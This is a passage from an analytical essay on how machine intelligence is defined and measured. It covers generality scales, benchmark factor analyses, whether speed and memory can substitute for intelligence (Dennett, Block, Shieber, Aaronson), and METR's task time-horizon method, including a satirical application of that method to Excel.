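Yampolskiy counts a system as general only if it can learn anything that any other system can learn. People fail this test because programs can do things that no unaided human could plausibly learn, such as estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice. Yampolskiy also uses an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut and reconnected them in a random order, even in infancy, the brain would never learn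 to see as well as it normally does, because it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A program that made no assumption about which inputs were neighbours would be unaffected by the reordering.

These examples show that human abilities are not universal, but not that people lack general intelligence in any useful sense. Chollet also believes that human abilities are not universal, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel. By Yampolskiy's definition, a machine that could learn everything except one obscure skill would not be general, and Yampolskiy accepts that this makes AGI the same as superintelligence. Treating generality as a matter of degree fits the same facts and still counts humans, the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts.

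### The calculator in a grid

The "Levels of AGI" paper from Google DeepMind keeps how well a system performs separate from how widely it can perform. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, arrange systems in a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Four of its six rows are enough to show the idea:

| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0: no AI | Calculator software | Websites that pay people to do small tasks |
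| Level 1: emerging | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Level 4: virtuoso | Deep Blue | None at the time |
| Level 5: superhuman | The chess program Stockfish | None at the time |

Morris and colleagues define superhuman performance as outperforming 100% of humans. A calculator does this at arithmetic, so it should be at Level 5 in the narrow column of their grid, but they put it at Level 0 only because they don't count it as AI. They can't easily justify this by saying that it merely follows a procedure, since one of their principles is to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it. They could have called the calculator superhuman and narrow without any harm, because the narrow column already keeps it from being an AGI.

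To fit the general column, a system must do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary. The five levels depend on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered, and the highest covers every mental task that humans do. This scale fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view better, although it still measures all kinds of breadth on a single dimension.

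### A thousand programs and a selector

If the calculator lacks breadth, engineers could try to supply it by adding more programs. For example, a computer could hold a thousand specialised programs, including the calculator, all at expert level, with a selector that reads each request and starts the right one.

Yampolskiy suggests that combining the best programs of 2020 for translation, games, art and so on would have produced a system that outperformed any person on average across all possible problems. He adds that the system would escape the theorems that no method can beat the others over all possible problems, because it could choose among many methods. This looks like a mistake, because the selector and its programs together make up one method, and the theorems apply to it too. The combined system could outperform a person on average only if some problems counted for more than others,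 and someone would have to decide how much each one counts.

The selector may also need more intelligence than the programs do. A phone full of apps is such a bundle, but its owner decides which app to open. Suppose the owner instead asks the phone, "My sister's train is late, so should I still book the table?" To work out what to do, the selector would need to know about trains, families and restaurants, so it would already have much of the general intelligence that the thousand programs were supposed to provide.

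Even with a good selector, the computer has no program to run when a task is new. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow systems as usually needing people to reprogram or reconfigure them after even a small change in the task, and general systems as able to handle situations their makers didn't expect. If the thousand programs covered 99% of requests, someone who made 50 requests a day would still make one that no program covered about every other day, and an engineer would have to add a program for it.

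The computer would also have to combine skills. Explaining a chess game to a child in Portuguese takes chess, teaching and translation, but the chess program may produce nothing the teaching program can use. A thousand programs make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so engineers can't write instructions for every combination. The computer would need a general way to pass results between programs and check that they fit together.

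The bundle also never learns, so it would score zero on Chollet's measure. Wang would say it has skills but no intelligence.

These gaps may not amount to a difference in kind. People may also be bundles to some extent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that humans are ready for certain mental operations, poor at others, and have no all-purpose mechanism. Engineers could also narrow each gap gradually, with more programs, better rules for combining them, and eventually a program that writes new programs. That last addition matters most because it would let the computer handle tasks that nobody had prepared it for. But this ability also comes in degrees. One machine might learn only new card games, while another could learn languages and trades.

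A system with a fixed list of skills differs from one that can extend its list, and systems can have this second ability to many degrees. A test may not reveal the difference, since a system would also pass if its fixed list were long enough to cover every task on the test. Today's language models present the same problem in a less obvious form, because an outsider often can't tell whether a model is applying a general ability or one of a huge number of skills that its developers trained separately.

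### Why one number works for people

People who favor a single score can cite evidence from human testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence since then and reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The factors from two quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. The factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

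These correlations make the choice of weights much less important. A and B in the example have opposite strengths to a degree that is unusual in people. If people who are better at one task are usually better at the rest, most reasonable sets of weights will rank them in nearly the same order, and a single score will be informative even if the exact weights are arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel follow Gardner in describing human intellectual skills as poorly correlated, which seems to be the weakest part of their case.

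But test scores could correlate without a single underlying ability, either because the tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities or because abilities help one another grow, as reading helps people learn history. If either explanation is right, *g* summarises a person's abilities but doesn't cause them. It also leaves about half of the variation in test scores unexplained, and it describes only people.

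### One factor in AI scores?

Language models' scores on different tests are also correlated. Krakauer treated models as if they were people taking a set of tests, and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of this reflects newer models being better at everything, but after he removed the trend over time, one factor still accounted for 77%.

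Other researchers have found similar results with different models and benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that accounts for almost 70%, along with up to two smaller factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half of the variation to one factor. Models that score high on its second factor, which was only borderline significant, do relatively well on long computer tasks and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. This factor is called "Claudiness" because a colleague recognised the pattern as that of Anthropic's Claude models.

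Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports that two benchmarks' rankings of models typically have a correlation of 0.73. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two on coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 one at almost anything.

Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as companies specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from the next six months. Each group contained only seven models. For the period after September 2024, he had complete results for just four models on four benchmarks, too few to confirm that a second factor had appeared. The decline is therefore a tentative finding, and his data include no models from 2026.

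Even a strong common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all, so the scores rise together. The benchmark results would look much the same either way. A contingent model would resemble the bundle of a thousand programs, with separate training data for each ability instead of a separate program.

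Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A benchmark unlike anything in the training data would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what is in the data. ARC-AGI-3 was perhaps the closest to such a benchmark. Inkling 2 Small did well on the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles but badly on ARC-AGI-3's games, which suggests that some models' skills don't carry over very far.

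A single index works less well when it has to include people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the reverse. To put people and models on one index, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Four separate scales predicted missing scores much better than the single index did.

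In late August 2026, the best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but below individual experts on abstract puzzles. The exact positions are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. GPT-6.2 has since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks behind the puzzle scale, so people may have lost their lead on puzzles.

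### Profiles that predict

Factor analysis finds patterns in the particular group of models tested, so adding new models can change the patterns. The General Scales project, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues began publishing in 2025, instead fixes the abilities in advance. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, this is because all mental tasks may draw on a moderate number of basic abilities that people, animals and machines have to different degrees.

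The first version uses the same 18 scales of ability and knowledge as Romero and colleagues. A language model rates how much each test question demands on every scale, from level 0 to level 5 or more. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives these examples for spatial and physical reasoning: copying text without regard to its layout (level 0), predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind (level 3), and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine (level 5). The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way, and people checked some of the ratings.

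A system's score on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Suppose a question demands level 4 in logical reasoning and level 2 in chemistry. A system with scores of 5 and 3 will probably answer it. One with scores of 8 and 1 has a higher average but will probably fail, because strong reasoning doesn't make up for the missing chemistry. The task's demands determine which abilities matter, so nobody has to choose weights. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes this as a way to predict results on new tasks and to explain failures, which a total score does poorly.

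But the method has trouble with very uneven systems, the kind Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to produce. To score one ability, the researchers use only questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a system at level 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and level 1 in natural sciences. It will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in the first and level 3 in the second, because it doesn't know enough natural science. But the failure will lower its score for formal sciences.

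The questions are also all in text, so a calculator would score zero on every scale unless someone read the questions and pressed the keys. The best models have passed level 5 on every scale, but no question in the set is rated above 5, so their scores are extrapolated from how reliably they answer questions that are too easy for them.

### How much the levels depend on people

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* calls the scales "population-independent". This is true of the scoring, since evaluators can work out a model's profile without human results, and adding another model or person to the study doesn't change it. But the scales aren't absolute, because the definitions of some levels refer to people. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is what children learn in elementary school, level 3 is high school and level 5 is graduate study. Levels on the Volume scale depend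 on how long a competent person would need for the task, with level 5 starting at 16 hours.

The designers also wanted a level to mean about the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, each step up should leave a tenth as many of the world's people able to succeed. Romero and colleagues checked this against their estimates of how the whole world would do, and found that each step divides the number of people who succeed by about 32 on the Volume scale, 17 on the attention scale, 5 on the knowledge scale and 1 on the comprehension scale. The higher comprehension levels are therefore hardly more difficult for people than the lower ones.

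If these estimates are right, a system at level 4 in both Volume and comprehension is far more unusual by human standards in Volume than in comprehension. The numbers in a profile are therefore not yet comparable across scales. The estimates are also rough. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* rejects the extrapolation to all of humanity as too fragile, and compares models only with the results of 13- and 14-year-old pupils who took a real exam.

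Romero and colleagues propose adjusting the scales so that a given level represents the same share of people on every scale. This would make the numbers comparable by tying them more closely to human performance. They argue that measuring minds this way is not circular, because the average human foot could serve as a unit of length for things other than feet. But these scales stop at tasks that nobody can do, whereas a ruler marked in feet can measure a mountain.

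## How far speed and memory can replace intelligence

The test by Hendrycks and colleagues measures a profile of abilities that includes speed as one item among many. But speed also affects the other items, because a system that thinks faster can consider more before it has to answer. If enough speed could make up for any other weakness, a calculator would only need to be fast at more things to count as intelligent. Memory could also stand in for intelligence, since a system that has stored an answer doesn't have to work it out.

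### A fast dog

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. He uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that only runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in some way beyond speed, which he finds hard to describe.

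Even the weak version, a human-like mind that is only faster, would be formidable. Vinge imagines a person locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner gets a year to plan for every 32 seconds that pass for the captors, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. A dog sped up by the same amount would presumably only scratch at the door more often, because on this view speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do without giving it new abilities.

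Nobody can run Vinge's experiment, and it mixes up thinking time with experience. A dog sped up a million times and fed once a day would wait about 2,700 years of its own time between meals and learn little while it waited. To give it a thousand years of living, someone would have to speed up its surroundings too. We can't be certain what such a dog would learn, especially if it also had a huge memory. But Vinge's guess seems right, because more time doesn't help with an idea that the dog's mind can't form.

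### An answer that comes too late

The best-known case for speed is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987), which argues that a creature isn't intelligent in practice if it can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself. Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. In one sense they have the same abilities, since they compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. If the fast machine takes a second to notice a car and step back, the slow one takes about eleven and a half days. Dennett thinks this difference in speed alone could justify calling the fast machine a mind but not the slow one.

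For Dennett, a mind's speed matters relative to the pace of its environment. If everything important in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. This standard therefore needs neither a human baseline nor a fixed number of steps per second.

Dennett suggested that biology might matter to intelligence because the brain is fast, not because living tissue has some mysterious power. In 1987 he cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. He was ready to bet that anything as quick-witted as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would be controlled by an organic brain. A single AI chip can now do more than 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the bet looks much worse, but the argument about deadlines doesn't depend on the bet.

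Vinge and Dennett can both be right, because a good mind can be too slow to be useful, and extra speed may not be enough to make a poor mind good. Once a system keeps up with its surroundings, extra speed lets it think more before each deadline, and how much that helps depends on what it does with the time. Calculators have long been fast enough for ordinary use, so someone adding up a restaurant bill wouldn't benefit from getting the answer in two milliseconds instead of 20.

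### When speed can stand in for quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) draws much the same distinction as Vinge. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does but faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that does things humans can't do in practice. Bostrom illustrates quality with whales and elephants, some of which probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do but have no complex language and little ability to plan far ahead.

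Speed can replace quality of thought on a problem if the fast mind already has a method that would eventually work and can recognise the answer when it arrives. It also needs somewhere to store intermediate results, or it will keep repeating itself. The work can't depend too much on waiting for the outside world, because thinking faster doesn't make a crop grow sooner. The method must also take few enough steps for the faster mind to finish in a practical amount of time. A sped-up dog would still fail at nearly all human problems, because it has no method that would eventually solve them.

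A better method can make up for a slower mind if it saves more steps than the mind loses by being slow. The slower mind still has to finish before the deadline, as Dennett would insist.

Bostrom adds that either form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other. A very fast human mind, for example, might spend ten thousand subjective years designing a better mind. This indirect method weakens the long-run case for distinguishing speed from quality, but only a mind already good enough to do the research could use it.

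### Twenty more parcels

Extra speed can add little to a simple search. Suppose a courier wants to divide parcels between two vans so that both carry exactly the same weight. Each parcel can go in either van, so each extra parcel doubles the number of arrangements, and n parcels can be arranged in 2ⁿ ways. A computer that checks a billion arrangements a second can check every arrangement of 41 parcels in an hour. A computer a million times as fast can do 61. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a millionfold speed-up always adds about 20 parcels, however many the computer could handle before.

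A better method helps far more. If every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, up to 100, the computer can go through the parcels one at a time and keep a list of the total weights it could put in the first van. For 1,000 parcels, the list never has more than 100,001 entries, so the job takes about 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second. Trying every arrangement would take about 10³⁰¹ steps. If the parcels' combined weight is an odd number of kilograms, the computer can skip the search because no equal split exists.

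In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the purer example of deciding whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person can answer no as soon as they notice that there is one pigeon too many. The standard programs for logical puzzles tried one placement after another, and the number of steps they needed grew exponentially with the number of pigeons. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of methods can't avoid this growth. Aaronson doesn't conclude that people have an ability that machines must lack. He says anyone who thinks so would have to explain why no efficient program could ever spot such patterns.

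Speed gets a calculator much further in arithmetic. Everyone knows a method for multiplication, for example, and the work grows slowly as the numbers get longer. The school method needs n² small products for two n-digit numbers, so a machine a million times as fast can multiply numbers with 1,000 times as many digits in the same time, going from 8 digits to 8,000 without a new idea.

The same arithmetic is much harder in reverse. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker: many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could say what the prime factors of 1,591 are. Someone who tries every possible divisor up to the square root does ten times as much work for every two extra digits. The table shows what a millionfold speed-up buys with each method, assuming about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position:

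| Task and method | Gain from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| Search every line of play in chess | Just under 4 more moves, counting both sides |
| Factor a number by trying every divisor | 12 more digits |
| Divide parcels by trying every arrangement | 20 more parcels |
| Multiply by the school method | 1,000 times as many digits |

Factoring a 250-digit number by trying every possible divisor could take up to 10¹²⁵ divisions, which no speed-up could make practical. Teams have factored numbers of that size by using better methods.

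A fast program can still beat one that relies on the judgment programmers know how to write down. When readers of Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* discussed chess, one pointed out that the old programs looked at every sequence of moves to a certain depth, so even as computers got exponentially faster, that depth grew only at a steady rate. Strong human players search far less because experience tells them which moves to ignore. But another reader recalled that in the early days of computer chess, programs that relied on brute force easily beat those that relied on rules of thumb.

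The essay's author wondered why effortless search and good judgment so often perform about equally well. A third reader suggested that we compare people with computers only at tasks where both have a chance, and not at tasks such as compiling spreadsheets. Famous matches such as Deep Blue's are therefore a poor guide to how well speed replaces judgment in general.

### A reply for every remark

Memory can also replace thinking. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes that, with enough memory, a lookup table can reduce computing to a minimum. A table of every product of two eight-digit numbers would have 8.1 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up about 54 petabytes, or some 2,700 large hard disks, which a big data centre could hold. The HP-35's routines, by contrast, took up only 768 instructions.

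In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of any good pun it makes.

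Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compares the machine with Jones, a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, we can't infer anything about Jones's intelligence from his play.

Block's argument still allows for intelligence in minds unlike ours. He would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us, even if they processed information quite differently. He also accepts that a machine built by people can have intelligence of its own if they gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. The lookup table lacks "richness" of information processing, which he admits he can't define.

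By this reasoning, a calculator is closer to intelligence than the table is. It can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, so it isn't echoing an answer the way Jones echoes a move. It still falls short of richness, because it has only a few methods, all of them fixed.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument and holds that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its use of language, not in its inner process. One obvious weakness of the machine is that a table made last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block answers that a person can be ignorant of the news and still be intelligent, so the programmers could imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe.

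### A table larger than the universe

The programmers would also run out of space. Consider a conversation of only 1,000 characters, or about 200 words, using 26 letters and a space. Each character has 27 possibilities, so the table needs

27¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³¹ entries

Most of the entries would be gibberish, and the programmers could save space by leaving them out. By a common estimate, each further character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, so there would still be about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible conversations of 1,000 characters, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

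Aaronson cites a limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any process we could observe. At one bit per character, a table would reach that many entries after about 405 characters, which is 24 seconds of conversation at 200 words a minute. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, similarly estimates that even a table that filled the universe couldn't pass a test lasting a minute or more. A real machine that passes a longer test can't be using a complete table.

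A machine could still pass with a partial table of stored answers, because a judge asks only a few of the possible questions. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, deals with this by treating the judge's questions as a random sample. Someone who throws 100 darts at random and finds that 75 have landed in a red area can be fairly sure that red covers more than half the board. Similarly, if a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible questions, its chance of responding sensibly to more than three quarters of k random ones is below e^(−k/16). That limit is about one in 500 for 100 questions and one in 140 million for 300. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of the possible questions, and a table covering that many would still be impossibly large.

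The calculation requires random prompts, but human judges don't ask questions at random. A developer who knows what judges usually ask could prepare a much smaller table, so a judge who wants to rule out memorised replies has to ask something unpredictable.

### What surviving the test is evidence for

Shieber agrees with Block that the table machine is logically possible, and so that passing the test doesn't strictly prove intelligence. But he thinks this makes no practical difference. He proposes that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This limit on storage rules out memorising every reply, and Shieber argues that passing a long enough test shows that a machine meets it. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and accepts that someone might find another reason why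 the test isn't enough.

Aaronson reports other people's reply to the claim that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. They say that to explain how a small, efficient program can hold a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Compactness might therefore be evidence of something more than the absence of a table. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on whether such a program would have a mind. He concludes more narrowly that anyone who says a computer could never pass the test has to argue about time and memory, because the table is finite and a computer with unlimited time and memory could pass.

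This argument does not make intelligence the same as efficiency. Suppose two programs hold equally good conversations, one using 10 gigabytes and the other 1,000. Both are so much smaller than the table that the argument gives no reason to call the smaller one more intelligent. Aaronson makes a similar point about time. He thinks the difference between n steps and 2n depends too much on details of technology to matter philosophically, unlike the difference between moderate and exponential growth in the number of steps as the problem gets larger. Under Yudkowsky's definition, by contrast, a system that gets the same results as another with half the resources is more intelligent.

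The calculator shows why compactness alone isn't enough to establish intelligence. Its 768 instructions replace a table of 54 petabytes, so it certainly isn't looking up its products. But the argument starts with a machine that can reply sensibly to anything, and the calculator can't converse at all. Its compactness is evidence only that it has a method for arithmetic.

Block has a good answer to the argument from size. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, and that definition fails if an unintelligent machine would meet it, even a machine that could never be built. He also points out that a rule against exponential storage or search concerns what happens inside the machine. Anyone who adds such a rule has accepted his main claim, that behavior alone doesn't show whether something is intelligent.

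Shieber's reply is useful for judging real machines, because an examiner needn't worry about a machine that can't exist. Block seems right about what intelligence is, and Shieber seems right about what we could reasonably infer from a long and unpredictable conversation.

### Quick people

Among people, mental speed and intelligence are somewhat correlated. In 2001 the psychologist Ian Deary and two colleagues reported results from 900 people in the west of Scotland, aged about 56. Those who reacted faster tended to score higher on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. The correlation between speed and score was 0.31 for pressing a key as soon as a signal appeared, and 0.49 for choosing the right one of four keys. Speed on the one-key task accounted for about a tenth of the variation in test scores, and speed on the four-key task for about a quarter.

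The reasoning test had a time limit, which may have helped quick people. But reaction times also correlate with scores on tests without a limit, so the limit can't fully explain the correlation. Faster processing might make reasoning easier, or good health and steady attention might improve both speed and reasoning.

Psychologists distinguish between speeded tests and power tests. A speeded test has items so easy that nearly everyone could get them all right with enough time, such as crossing out every letter *e* on a page, and the score depends on how many items a person finishes in time. A power test has difficult items and plenty of time, so the score depends mostly on which ones a person can solve. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats processing speed and reasoning as separate broad abilities for a similar reason. Slow people can be excellent reasoners, and many people could spend all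 afternoon on a hard puzzle without solving it.

The mental multiplication record is much closer to a speeded test. Most adults could get the right product with a pencil and enough time, but Shukla can do it in 15 seconds without a pencil. A calculator has the same kind of advantage over Shukla that Shukla has over most adults.

Quick reactions, like skill at multiplication, are evidence of other abilities only in people. A calculator would have reacted faster than any of the 900 Scots, but no one could have predicted anything about its reasoning from that.

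### More computation for each question

Language models are a better test of what extra thinking can do, because researchers can give the same model more computation and see whether its answers improve. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported how R1-Zero, a model trained to write out its reasoning, did on a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. The model got 71.0% of the answers right with one try at each question. When it used 64 times as much computation, trying each question 64 times and giving its most common answer, it got 86.7% right and made less than half as many errors.

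Taking the most common answer helps only if the model already gets the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Otherwise, more attempts make it more consistently wrong. If something can check the answers, as a computer can check a formal proof, a single success is enough. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. If p is 1%, a hundred attempts succeed 63% of the time. If p is one in a billion, even a 50% chance takes about 700 million attempts. Computation can therefore replace ability when the model has a reasonable chance to begin with. When it has almost none, a better model is usually the cheaper solution.

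More reasoning can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found that some models made more mistakes on simple counting questions with irrelevant details when they reasoned for longer. On other tasks, more reasoning helps little. With its memory features, GPT-6 Astra did almost as well on ARC-AGI-3 without extra reasoning as with it.

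These results fit the parcel problem fairly well. Extra computation helps when a system has a method that sometimes works, and helps less or not at all when it doesn't. A model's accuracy can also vary with how much computation it may use, so asking how accurate a model is without specifying that amount is incomplete.

### Why good eyes go with slow sums

Most people recognise a friend in a crowd without effort but struggle to multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. This looks odd if the brain has one general speed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel include among the well-known limitations of human thought that we do arithmetic slowly and that it takes up all our attention.

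Slate Star Codex compares the brain to a powerful computer that a girl's parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks in the game. The computer performs billions of operations a second, but the calculator performs only one or two. On this theory, our brains have machinery suited to seeing and moving, and do arithmetic in a similarly roundabout way.

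The gap is enormous on the estimate that Dennett cited, which puts the brain at perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second. By the school method, Shukla would work out about four small products in that time. That is roughly 240 trillion operations for each product. The brain estimate is rough and Shukla may use shortcuts, but neither could plausibly account for a gap that large.

How the brain is built explains much of the mismatch. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a computer processor can take two billion steps in that time, so the brain must get its speed from billions of neurons working at once. This suits vision well, because different neurons can process different parts of the scene. Mental multiplication, as people learn it, is a long sequence in which each step depends on earlier results, and we have to hold those results in working memory, which has room for only four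 or five items. Practice probably helps by turning some of the sequence into patterns that a person recognises immediately, as chess masters say they do with board positions.

*Slate Star Codex* also says that the brain solves complicated equations whenever someone catches a ball. This may overstate the math involved, because fielders can reach a high ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady rate, without calculating where it will land. But they still have to find the ball against the background and control dozens of muscles in time.

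A calculator would be very slow at recognising images even with the right program. A compact image-recognition program of the kind that runs on phones does roughly half a billion multiplications for each picture. The Hewlett-Packard 9100A takes 22 milliseconds for each multiplication, so it would need about four months to recognise a cat in one picture, if the program could fit in its memory.

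## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Tasks that take people a long time can be quick for a calculator, and vice versa, so human working time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, still uses human working time to measure difficulty, and its results have influenced forecasts, investment and politics. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

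### From human hours to a time horizon

METR first times skilled people on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to very slow results than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

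The model then tries each task, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. A better model has a higher α, and β sets how much each doubling of human time lowers the model's chances. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α ÷ β. This t is the model's 50% time horizon.

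Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes. The model's chances are then:

| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

The 50% horizon is 128 minutes, because 4.2 ÷ 0.6 = 7 and 2⁷ = 128. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be about 26 minutes.

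The 128 minutes are human working time and measure how hard the tasks are for people. The model might run for much less time or much more. METR says models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

A model's chance of completing a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time and failed another third every time. Something other than length evidently made some of these tasks easy for it and others too hard.

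### The spreadsheet with a 54-week horizon

A satirical essay posted online in 2026 applied METR's method to Microsoft Excel. The satire works because the calculation follows METR's steps. However, the figures are meant to make a point, and an AI-detection program rated the text as entirely AI-written, so the figures should not be treated as research.

The essay's 23 tasks include grocery receipts, payroll, a loan schedule and the inversion of a large matrix. The human times are for someone working by hand. For the Excel runs, a person types in the numbers but contributes no thought. Excel completes 19 of the tasks. One run scores zero because the person typing develops a repetitive strain injury at row 14,203. Another failure comes from a bug that makes Excel treat 1900 as a leap year, and a third from a ledger with more rows than a worksheet can hold.

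The fitted curve gives Excel an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours and a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. According to the essay, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then the best model on METR's chart, had an 80% horizon of only about three hours. The essay's narrator therefore raises the estimated probability of a spreadsheet catastrophe by 2035 from 0.1% to between 5% and 10%.

The serious objection is that human time doesn't track difficulty for a machine that works differently from people. Adding 10,000 numbers by hand takes ten times as long as adding 1,000, but the two jobs are equally easy for Excel. Excel fails when the data exceeds its row limit or includes an unusual date, and neither has much to do with how long a person would need.

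In the essay's own numbers, Excel's headline 50% horizon of 54 weeks is 2,160 hours at 40 hours a week, more than 300 times its 80% horizon. The ratio is about five for the model in the table above and was at least five for Mythos Preview. Excel's curve is therefore very flat. Each doubling of human time lowers its odds of success by about 15%, compared with 45% for the model in the table. A reader couldn't see this from the headline figure alone, but could tell from both horizons that human time was a poor predictor for Excel.

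### A person with a computer

Kwa replied in the parody's comments that even in 1985 nobody would have inverted a 200 × 200 matrix by hand, so the work was never worth weeks of anyone's wages. He said the right comparison is a programmer with a reasonably fast computer, who would need perhaps an hour or two.

This is a good answer to the parody, and it also applies to the calculator. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers might take an adult five minutes on paper. With a calculator that has a long enough display, it takes about nine seconds, nearly all of it typing. So if human working time is measured with a calculator allowed, a machine gets no credit for beating people who lack one.

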